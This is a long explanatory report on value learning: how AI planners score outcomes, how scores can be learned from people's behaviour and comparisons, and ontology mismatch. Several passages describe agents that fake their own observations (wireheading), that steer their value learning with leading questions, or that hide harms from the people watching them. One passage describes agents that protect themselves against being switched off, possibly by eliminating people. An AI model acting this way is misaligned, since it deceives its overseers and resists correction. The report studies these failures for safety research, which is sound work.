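# How AI systems could learn to score outcomes by desirability, and how good the scores must be

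## What does it mean for an AI system to score outcomes by desirability?

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a machine could learn from people which outcomes are better and which are worse, so that programmers don't have to specify this fully in advance. Any system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences also needs a way to rank the outcomes it predicts, usually by giving each one a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Daniel Dewey formalized value learning in 2011, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, described its open problems in 2015. A central worry is that a machine may never be able to recover people's values exactly from anything it can observe, in which case someone has to determine how much error is tolerable.

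Economists and philosophers call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward or, with the sign reversed, cost or loss. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley also counts value functions, objective functions and preference orderings as equivalents. "Desirability score" is a plain description that covers them all.

### Prediction, score and choice

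A system of this kind has three parts. The world model predicts: given what the system has observed and a plan it might carry out, the model lists the outcomes that could follow and how probable each is. An outcome can be the state of the world at some moment or a whole course of events. The desirability score gives each outcome its number. The planner then searches through the available plans for the one with the highest expected score, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities:

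expected score of a plan = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome under that plan) × (score of the outcome)

Suppose a planner is comparing two plans. Plan A has a 0.9 probability of leading to a good outcome, worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of leading to a bad one, worth −50. Its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Plan B is certain to lead to an outcome worth 5, so the planner chooses B. Now suppose these are the true scores, which reflect people's values, but the system has learned a score of −30 for the bad outcome. It still ranks the three outcomes correctly, but plan A's expected score is now 9 − 3 = 6, so the planner chooses A. It makes this error whenever the learned score for the bad outcome is above −40.

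This mistake lowers the average true score by only 1, from 5 to 4, but it exposes the people affected to a one-in-ten chance of −50 when they could have had a certain 5.

A fault in the world model can produce the same wrong choice. If the scores are correct but the model puts the probability of the bad outcome below one in twelve (about 8.3 per cent) when it is really 10 per cent, the system again chooses plan A. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which fault caused it. But the two faults need different repairs, because more accurate probabilities won't correct a score of −30 that should have been −50.

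Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change which plan has the highest expected score. If every score in the example is doubled and then raised by 100, plan A comes to 108 and plan B to 110, so B still wins. The zero point and the size of the unit therefore have no meaning. The order of the outcomes matters, and so does the relative size of the gaps between them. In the example, the bad outcome scores 55 less than the sure outcome and the good outcome scores 5 more, a ratio of eleven to one. The odds in favour of the good outcome are only nine to one, so the gamble is worse than the sure outcome. If the bad outcome scored −30, the ratio would be seven to one, and the gamble would be better at the same odds. A learner that knew only which outcomes people prefer, and not how strongly, could not tell whether the gamble was worth taking.

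John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a kind of converse in the 1940s. Anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some score, and those choices determine the score except for the shift and stretch just described. Researchers often cite the theorem as the reason to model an ideal chooser as maximising an expected score.

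A single number may not capture everything people care about. Eckersley objects that some objectives, perhaps including liberty and health, are independent of each other and can't be reduced to a common scale. A planner that has to carry out one plan will strike some balance between them however it is designed, but this only partly answers the objection, because a fixed exchange rate may not be the right balance. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also argues that representing values as simple utility functions has obscured their rational structure, in which one value can often be inferred from another. For example, someone who cares about jogging because it keeps her healthy would stop caring about it if it ruined her knees. A list of scores for jogging and health records that she values both but omits the connection between them, which a learner would need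 in a situation it has no data about.

### Why a better world model does not supply the score

Even a highly intelligent system could understand what people want without doing it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very powerful system told to cure cancer. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for tests. The system may well understand that its operators would be horrified, but understanding their intention does not compel it to act on it. Soares compares this to humans, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction but still use contraceptives.

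Soares concedes that natural selection has no intentions, but the argument doesn't depend on that analogy. It follows from the fact that the planner chooses based on probabilities and scores. If the scores don't refer to human wishes, those wishes can affect the choice only through the probabilities, for example through a forecast that the operators will object and try to intervene. Even a perfect forecast may give the planner no reason to stop.

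However, a good world model does contain detailed information about what people want, because people are part of the world and predicting them well requires it. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an exploratory essay, divides a powerful system into a world model, a general-purpose search and a "targeting process", which is whatever maps things in the world model onto the goal of the search. On this account, a better world model makes the search more effective at reaching whatever goal it has. It can also make the goal itself more accurate, but only if an adequate targeting process is already in place. Without one, the system only gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. This seems right, since the world model may contain the information, but some part of the design still has to extract it and turn it into a score.

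### Soares's problem and Dewey's learner

Soares argues against writing the score by hand because human goals have many dimensions, and a planner has no reason to protect any dimension that the formula omits. A reader of the post announcing *The Value Learning Problem* disagreed and proposed life expectancy, adjusted for health, as an approximate starting point. Another reader replied that a simple adjustment would leave out things people care about, while one that included everything that makes a life good would bring back the original problem of specifying human goals. The first reader rightly answered that rough measures still help in comparing societies, but comparing existing societies demands much less of a measure than searching every possible plan for the one that raises it most.

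Soares's alternative borrows from image recognition, where a trained recogniser can find cats in a video even though nobody can write down a formal criterion for a cat. He imagines a system that builds a causal model of its universe, rates the outcomes it could bring about and carries out the action that leads to the best one. The system must also treat certain observations as labelled examples and change its ratings in response to them. He defines the value learning problem as how to build such a system so that it reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. The system has to acquire detailed information about what people consider valuable and base its choices on it. Soares acknowledges that the sketch is a simplification, which leaves open what an outcome is and what a set of labelled outcomes would look like.

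Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already described an agent that never settles on one score. It keeps a whole collection of candidate scores and weighs each by its probability given the evidence so far. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule in plain words: the agent considers every possible future history of its own actions and observations, and judges each history by the weights that the candidate scores would have if that history came to pass. In symbols, with *a* for an action, *h* for a complete history and *U* for a candidate score:

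value of *a* = Σ over *h* of P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σ over *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for one history, and the outer sum averages over histories, as an ordinary planner does.

The same post illustrates the agent with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to someone's workplace or to their home. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the drone gives probability 0.7 to the candidate on which only delivery to the workplace counts and 0.3 to the one on which only delivery to the home counts. Delivery to the right place scores 10 and to the wrong place 0, the longer trip home subtracts 4, and sending a question first subtracts 1. Flying straight to the workplace then has an expected score of 7, and flying straight home has −1. Asking and then following the answer has an expected score of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8, so the drone asks. It does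 so without being programmed to be curious, because the formula scores each future using the evidence the drone would have by then.

This way of counting distinguishes a value learner from an ordinary reinforcement learner, which is trained to collect as much reward as possible. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book, compares how the two treat an owner who says "friendly" when pleased. The reinforcement learner tries to hear the word as often as possible. The value learner treats the word as a clue to what has value, and it may do something it expects no praise for if its learned values support the act.

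Dewey's agent may prefer misleading evidence if P(*U* | *h*), the rule for updating the weights, is badly chosen. Suppose the drone can also ask a leading question to which everybody answers "workplace". If the rule treats that answer as reliable, the drone can predict that asking will make it certain that the shorter trip was the right one, worth 9, so it will prefer the leading question to the honest one. Under a sound rule, the weights would stay at 0.7 and 0.3, because people give that answer regardless of what they want, and the drone would value the leading question at 6. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied the general danger that an agent which learns its values while acting may steer the learning towards values that suit it. He worked out when this danger arises for some types of agent, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Keeping many candidates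 therefore saves the designer from having to supply the score, but the designer must still start with a sound rule for what counts as evidence for one.

### A score for everything, or for one task

Researchers call value learning ambitious when it aims to score the whole future, and narrow when it aims to score outcomes for a limited job, such as booking a journey within a budget. Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious kind as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. A system that optimises this function could do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them.

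Shah treats this as a problem of definition and assumes unlimited computing power and data from people placed in any simulated situation, with false memories to match. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as that a system might act on its score before the learning has converged, or that the score might stop being valid in conditions unlike those of the training. If ambitious value learning fails even with these resources, better engineering won't make it work. Shah introduced the idea to argue that it is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

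The narrow version requires much less, because a system that learns to book journeys doesn't have to score the distant future. But a narrow score is enough only while the plans available to the system have narrow effects. Soares uses the example of curing cancer, which sounds like a single task, because a powerful enough planner would find ways of doing it that affect almost everything people value. He concludes that such a system would need detailed knowledge of human values to do even simple tasks safely.

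### Which systems have this structure

The nearest match among existing systems is model-based reinforcement learning. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) lists the standard parts of a reinforcement learner: a policy that picks actions, a reward signal, and a value function that estimates future reward. Some designs add an internal model of the environment. With this model, the system can simulate sequences of actions before choosing one, as *The Sociable's World Models* describes. In a board game, the rules provide the score, so the engineering effort can go into prediction and search. Outside games, somebody has to choose the reward, and value learning is meant to help with that choice.

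The most prominent proposal to build general AI on this plan is Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun is a Turing Award winner and was for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) summarises the proposal's six modules, three of which correspond to the parts described above. A world model predicts the future states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. A cost module rates the agent's "discomfort" in each state as a single number, so lower is better. An actor looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and carries out its first step, and then the cycle can repeat.

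The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it, and it covers such things as damage to the agent and violations of built-in behavioural limits. The other half, the critic, learns to forecast the intrinsic cost from the current state. LeCun (2022), in slides for a colloquium, equates it with the critic of ordinary reinforcement learning. Although part of the scoring is learned, the design is not a value learner in Dewey's or Soares's sense, because the designer still decides what the intrinsic cost penalizes and the critic only learns to predict it.

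LeCun regards the explicit objective as a safety advantage. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and said that language models instead depend on fine-tuning for their safety. He has a point, since a planner that must check each step against a fixed cost is easier to reason about than behavior spread through a network's weights. But the benefit depends on what the cost contains. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* objected that many naive choices, such as making human pain a cost, seem to lead straight to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. Meta AI's summary listed the training of the critic among the details still to be defined, and offered no method for deriving the intrinsic cost from what people value.

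LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion in seed funding to pursue the proposal. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeCun gave no definite date for a first world model, The News reports in *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero published a study claiming that a small model with suitable training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. If the claim holds up, it supports the predicting part of the design, but it doesn't help determine what the cost module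 should contain.

Chatbots also involve a learned score, but it is usually used only during training. Developers typically collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. It gets no forecast of what will happen once somebody acts on the answer, so the score for a reply about the dose of a medicine reflects how the reply strikes a reader, not whether the patient recovers. The distinction between scoring answers and scoring outcomes is less sharp for systems trained to operate software, where the score may depend on a very small outcome, such as whether the program finally runs.

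A planner that acts on the wider world raises three questions. The first is whether to score the system's sensor readings, a person's picture of events, or the events themselves. The second is how to learn the scores from people, who disagree, make mistakes and seldom say how much worse one thing is than another. The third is how good the scores must be before anyone lets a planner act on them, since they will contain errors like the −30 that should have been −50.

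## What should be scored: sensor readings, the human's picture of the world, or the AI's?

A score has to be a function of something the system can compute. The designer could define it on the readings from cameras and other sensors, on events as a person would describe them, or on events as the system's own world model represents them. Sensor readings seem easiest to use because they keep the same form however much the system learns about the world, but a planner scored only on its sensor readings has a reason to take control of the sensors.

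### Scores on sensor readings

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the system and the outside world. With each action, the system also sends the box a small program, which the box runs on incoming observations before they reach the system. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the system can make it show anything.

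They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power that differ mainly in what they score. The first is a reinforcement learner, whose reward arrives as part of its observations, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it would expect without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

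*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it switches when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent that pursues a goal also fakes its observations if it judges success by them. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with each step of delay. If faking the observations takes two steps and doing the real task takes ten, faking has the higher expected value when the agent gives the box a probability of existing above 2^(2 − 10), or 1 in 256. An agent that scores its own correct predictions uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

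Only the agent that scores how much it learns avoids using the box constantly, because a box it has programmed itself can't teach it much about the outside world. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, not theorems. The knowledge-seeking agent shows that a score can direct a system towards the outside world, but few people would want a powerful system whose only aim is to learn as much as possible.

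Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that a system that spends its time feeding itself rewards would be harmless. They also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement learner then has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the learner collects the maximum reward for as long as nobody changes its code. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could secure by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, possibly including people who might switch it off.

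### Scores on the modelled world

Bill Hibbard proposed defining the score on the variables inside the world model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) illustrates this with a world of three on-off variables. They usually step through a fixed cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The system's inputs show two of the variables, and it can overwrite both inputs at any time. It scores 1 for correctly guessing the third variable, which it never sees, and 0 for a wrong guess.

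The hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so a system that leaves its inputs alone can guess correctly every time. If it overwrites them for one step, it must rely on the usual pattern and is right only 99 per cent of the time. If it keeps overwriting them, its accuracy approaches that of a coin toss. Faking the inputs can't raise the score, because the score depends on the hidden variable. Hibbard proves that this system does not use the delusion box.

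In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and the people close to him, and he judges that future by his current values. He accepts that the design needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But he points out that any agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures of this kind, which are much simpler than self-delusion.

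Moving the score into the world model does not prevent every kind of self-delusion, because the sensors are part of the world too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a score defined as the reward that reaches the system after any distortion. This score is a function of the modelled world, but the planner still maximises it by distorting the reward. This behaviour is usually called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. To prevent it, the score must depend only on the part of the world that the distortion does not affect. Even then, a system that is still learning its score can shift its evidence towards scores that are easier to satisfy, as the sandwich drone does when it asks a leading question.

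Hibbard's design also requires the designer to refer to variables that don't exist yet. A designer of a chess system knows the whole model in advance and can write the score in its terms, but a system in the physical world has to learn most of its model. Hibbard therefore suggests writing a specification that the system matches to its model later. For example, the score might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with names, descriptions and photographs to identify John Smith. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, but expects human designers to know enough about the world to write flexible specifications. That is plausible for a particular man with a name and a face, but less so for his health, because people disagree about what health includes and a detailed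 model of his body may contain no single variable for it.

### Translating between two pictures of the world

The things people value belong to an ontology, the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that changing an ontology usually changes values too, since nobody can prioritize civil rights without believing that such rights exist. A system that describes the world differently from people may have no way to represent what they want.

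A vacuum cleaner is a simple example. In its owner's ontology, the floor is a row of squares, each clean or dirty, and the machine is on one of them. The ontology also includes rules for how each action changes the floor and what the owner then observes. Her score is the total cleanliness over time, with later moments counting for less. A system that watches her operate the machine might record that she cleans a square and sees that it is clean, moves right to another clean square, moves right again to a dirty one, and cleans that too. From a long enough record, it could infer that she wants clean squares. But the system's own model may describe only the size and position of every grain of dust, with no variable for "clean".

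The simplest approach is to assume that the owner uses the same ontology as the system. Standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer people's goals from their actions, make this assumption because they don't distinguish between the two ontologies. As a result, they can infer the wrong goal when someone acts out of ignorance. Suppose someone pours water onto burning oil because she doesn't know that this spreads the fire. A system that assumes she has the same information it does will conclude that she wanted a bigger fire, unless it also has a detailed account of how her beliefs differ from its own, which would amount to a model of her ontology.

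Once the system has learned the person's ontology and her score, it could plan by imitating her, which would make it about as good at the task as she is. It could also search for the plan that her model of the world predicts will score best. This would help with a timetable that has thousands of constraints, because she can recognise a solution she could never have found. But the system would then make no use of its own, better predictions. If she believes that mixing bleach with ammonia makes a stronger cleaning product, it may choose the mixture even though its own model predicts a toxic gas.

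To use everything it knows, the system has to plan with its own model and translate her score into that model's terms. It needs a mapping that takes a history described in the system's terms and gives a probability to each history, described in the person's terms, that it may correspond to. The translated score is the average of her scores, weighted by those probabilities:

score of system history *w* = Σ over person's histories *h* of P(*h* | *w*) × (person's score of *h*)

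Suppose the system predicts a particular arrangement of dust on the kitchen floor. The mapping gives a 0.7 probability that this arrangement corresponds to "clean", which the owner scores 1, and a 0.3 probability that it corresponds to "dirty", which she scores 0. The arrangement's score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This number may reflect only uncertainty about which of her words applies, even when the system has located every grain of dust exactly. The planner still scores this slightly dusty floor the same as a 70 per cent chance of a spotless floor and a 30 per cent chance of a filthy one, though she might reasonably prefer the dusty floor.

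The system also has to infer the person's ontology, and several ontologies may explain her behaviour equally well, each with its own score. Averaging those scores requires a common scale, which her behaviour doesn't provide, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which choice ranks highest. A score that runs from 0 to 100 will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1, even if the system considers both equally likely.

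### Where a mapping could come from

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, made an early attempt to construct such a mapping automatically. He was concerned with a single system that replaces its own ontology, but the mathematics is the same. His example is a system that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the system can't make plans towards its goal until it has worked out what the goal means in the new model.

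His method works on models with a finite number of states. It looks for a translation φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a second translation, written φ⁻¹, in the other direction. If the translations are good, either model can stand in for the other. The system should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and arrive at nearly the same prediction that the new model makes directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. Let *T* be a model's table of how an action changes the state and *A* its table of which observations each state produces, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The method then minimises

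Σ over actions of D(*T*₁ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + the same terms with the two models exchanged

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on a system that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. He ran a simple search for a translation ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The resulting translation matches each end of the new corridor, and the position next to it, to its counterpart in the old one. It splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end therefore keeps its score of 1 and every other position scores 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second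 position from the left, that position would still score 1, but the new middle position would score 0.503 although nobody had said anything about it.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The corridor is also an unusually easy case, because the system can detect when it is at either end. The position it values produces the same distinctive observation in both models, which helps the method translate between them, but no such observation marks friendship.

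This difficulty arises even for a goal much simpler than human values. *Ontology identification* considers a system with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamond. Its designers don't have to work out what people want, but they must specify diamond in a way that still makes sense after the system changes its picture of physics in ways they did not foresee.

A mapping is most likely to fail when no human concept fits, because its probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the descriptions is good. Suppose a person's ontology divides people into the living and the dead, and the system considers making a detailed computer copy of a dead woman's brain. The mapping will split the probability between "alive" and "dead", and the planner will compare the resulting score with those of ordinary outcomes. That score won't show that the person has never thought about such a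 case. The planner will also tend to choose strange outcomes that the mapping happens to rate too highly, so the mapping has to be reliable in situations where nobody can easily check it.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of mapping is worth studying separately. Critics argue that a value learner must already distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, and that a false picture of the world is just one source of mistakes. A method that solved this general problem would also handle mismatched ontologies, whereas a perfect mapping would not let the system tell a person's other mistakes from her wishes. The critics also doubt that human concepts are simply coarser descriptions of physical facts. A person's knowledge of her dog must ultimately depend on the dog's particles, but she doesn't store it in that form, and the two descriptions may not match at any level of detail.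 The critics would prefer to study how well human judgements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Supporters largely accept the first argument. They reply that a mapping would still be useful for physical tasks such as making diamond, and that nobody has a promising direct approach to the general problem. Both replies are fair, but they justify the mapping only for limited tasks. For a system meant to score everything people value, the critics have the better argument, because the mapping can only translate a human score that the system has already learned.

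### Values about things that nobody sees

Planning with the person's own model avoids the need for a mapping, but it has a worse fault than ignorance of chemistry. People care about how things really are, and a plan that looks good to them may not be good. John Wentworth described this difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. He observes that people's values are mostly about latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that she doesn't observe directly. For example, she infers a friend's loyalty from what the friend does, but she wants the loyalty itself, not just signs of it.

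Wentworth imagines a system that tries to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One of these worlds includes a genocide in a country he rarely hears about. Unless the system already identifies the genocide as important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it, and he will rank that world about as highly as the same world without it. *The pointers problem distilled* concludes that a system trained only on such rankings will treat suffering as acceptable if people can't see it. Hiding a harm is often easier than preventing it, so a planner may have a reason to hide it. The delusion box poses the same problem, except that it manipulates the system's sensors rather than what the person sees and hears.

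Asking people for their best estimates of the hidden quantities doesn't fully solve this. Someone may care whether the workers who made her shirt were well treated but never have estimated it, and the evidence available to her may not settle the question. Sometimes the variable corresponds to nothing in the world, as when a person wants to please the spirits of her ancestors and there are no spirits. A system might then serve the respect for family behind her wish, tell her what it believes, or carry out the ritual anyway. The right choice seems to depend on what she would want, so a general rule for matching one model to another can't determine it.

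The system's own world model may still contain facts that people can't see. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, posed the problem of getting such facts out, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, but the system may have predicted the theft. The designers want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

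They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those. A direct translator puts what the system knows into human terms. The other kind predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree whenever that person is right, but give different answers when the thief fools the camera. Training strictly for the simplest reporter that fits could exclude the translator, because it may have to work from a very large and sophisticated model, according to the discussion in *Implications of automated ontology identification*.

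A more direct approach is to look inside the model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that if people could read and edit a system's world model, they could find the variable for the diamond and define the score on it, which would solve both the pointers problem and the vault problem. The essay gives two main reasons to expect such a model to be readable. First, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so different learners, including people and machines, arrive at roughly the same ones. Second, many parts of an advanced system would need to draw on its world model, which should push the model towards a consistent format.

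The experimental evidence the essay cites counts against a unified world model. Researchers used a technique called ROME to edit individual facts inside a language model, and in one case they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model answered questions about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese likewise failed to carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The essay suggests that a unified world model exists and researchers haven't found it yet, or that only more capable systems will develop one. Either could be true, and these were early models, so the result is little guide to the most capable systems of 2026. But both explanations could be offered after almost any negative finding, so they only weakly support the hypothesis.

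If researchers find the right variable, designers could attach value to it directly instead of teaching the system a score from outside. This should work best for things like diamonds, but the essay concedes that people may be too inconsistent for "human values" to be a definite concept in anyone's world model.

### States or whole histories

A designer who has chosen an ontology still has to decide whether to score the state of the world at a given moment or the whole course of events. Suppose a woman promises to visit a friend in hospital. In one history she goes, and in another she stays at home because she can't be bothered. Fifty years later both are dead, nobody remembers the promise, and the world is the same in both histories. A score that depends only on the final state must rate the two histories equally, although most people think she did wrong by staying at home.

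Manipulation raises the same problem. A system could lead someone to an opinion by giving her sound reasons or by exploiting her fears, and she might end up with the same opinion either way. If she values her autonomy, the score has to depend on how she reached that opinion.

Adding up scores over time helps with part of this. The vacuum cleaner's owner might score each moment 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty, and give each moment 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. A floor that is clean now and dirty for the next two moments then scores 1, while a floor that is dirty now and clean for the next two scores 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The total depends on when things happen and how long they last, which a score on the final state can't capture. But each moment is still rated separately, so the total misses cases where earlier events matter, such as an afternoon at home that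 is wrong only because it breaks an earlier promise.

The designer could fix this by adding any open promises to the description of each state. Breaking one would then immediately lower the score. In principle, the state can include any fact about the past, provided the designer knows in advance which facts will matter. However, the score must depend on the promise itself, not on anyone's memory or record of it. Otherwise the planner can keep its score high by erasing the record, which is another form of self-delusion.

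Scoring whole histories avoids having to choose which facts to carry forward, but there are far too many histories to score one by one. With three squares that can each be clean or dirty, and a machine that can stand on any of them, the vacuum cleaner's world has 24 states. Ten steps allow 24^10 sequences of states, or about 63 trillion, though the machine's rules exclude most of them. Translating between ontologies also becomes harder, since single states are more natural to match than whole histories. But a state-by-state translation may miss a promise entirely, because no arrangement of particles at one moment shows that two people reached an understanding the week before.

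Without assumptions about its structure, a score on histories can fit whatever a person does, because it can give 1 to the history she brought about and 0 to all the others. A learner therefore has to assume some structure, such as a sum over moments or a short list of facts that carry forward.

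## How can a system learn the scores from people?

### From what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a score that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, traces the problem to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent something to pursue. They also noted that a score often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what the person does in every situation. A score can also cover situations outside the record. If the park where a woman walks every day is closed, a system that has only copied her walk has nothing to copy, but one that has learned she likes trees can look for a street with trees.

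The learner tries out candidate scores. For each one, it works out how someone with that score would act, compares this with the record and adjusts the candidate to improve the match. A planner can then use the score that explains the behaviour best, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes. In the basic version, the learner assumes that the person always acts in the best possible way. Since real people don't, a common alternative assumes only that better actions are exponentially more likely. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, gives the rule in this form:

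probability of action *a* = e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / Σ over available actions *b* of e^(*Q*(*b*)/λ)

*Q*(*a*) is the total score the person can expect if she takes action *a* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number λ measures how erratic her choices are. When λ is close to zero, she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random.

Suppose the woman can walk to work by the main road or through the park. If she cares only about time, she scores the road 10 and the park 8. If she also likes trees, she scores the road 10 and the park 11. With λ set to 1, she would walk through the park 12 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for the two sets of scores will give the set that includes trees a probability of 86 per cent after one walk through the park, and more than 99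 per cent after three. With λ set to 10, the same three walks raise it only to 61 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate at which people act against their own wishes. Many other scores would also fit her walks equally well.

She may also act on a false belief, like the person who pours water onto burning oil. A learner can sometimes allow for this if it already knows something about her. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. If the learner has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably took the can by mistake.

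The method has worked in driving, where systems use learned scores to predict the paths of vehicles and to guide self-driving cars through places that were not in the demonstrations. Driving suits the method because drivers show what they care about thousands of times a day. The method is less suited to catastrophes that have never happened, because nobody has had the chance to show what they think of them.

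### From comparisons

People usually find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a number. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice:

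probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, which means the odds are three to one. The gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A scores 1.10 more than B. If people choose B over C 90 per cent of the time, the odds are nine to one and B scores 2.20 more than C. A therefore scores 3.30 more than C, which corresponds to odds of 27 to one. The model predicts that people will choose A over C 96 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

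To fit the model, a developer adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing a total penalty, to which each choice adds the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. If A's score is 1.10 above B's, a choice of A over B adds 0.29 and a choice of B over A adds 1.39. When people choose A 75 times out of 100, that gap gives the lowest total. For a chatbot's reward model, the developer replaces the separate scores with a network, which can also score answers nobody has judged.

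The fit produces the relative sizes of gaps that a planner needs to weigh risks, but only by assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. That assumption often fails. Almost everyone would rather find eleven pounds than ten, though the difference hardly matters, while a town may split evenly over which of its two hospitals to close, though residents care much more about that choice. When everybody makes the same choice, the model fits best with an infinite gap. So if everybody prefers a sure 5 to a disaster, their answers can't distinguish a disaster worth −30 from one worth −50. A question about a gamble would reveal more. Someone who takes the sure 5 over the gamble described earlier places the disaster below −40, provided she has a good sense of what a one-in-ten chance means.

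People's choices may also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then no set of scores fits them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then finds the scores whose predicted percentages come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Suppose each win in the cycle happens 75 per cent of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fit gives A, B and C the same score. If nobody compares A with C, it puts A 2.20 ahead of C and predicts that A wins 90 per cent of the time, when C would really win 75 per cent. The learned scores can therefore depend on which pairs people were asked to compare.

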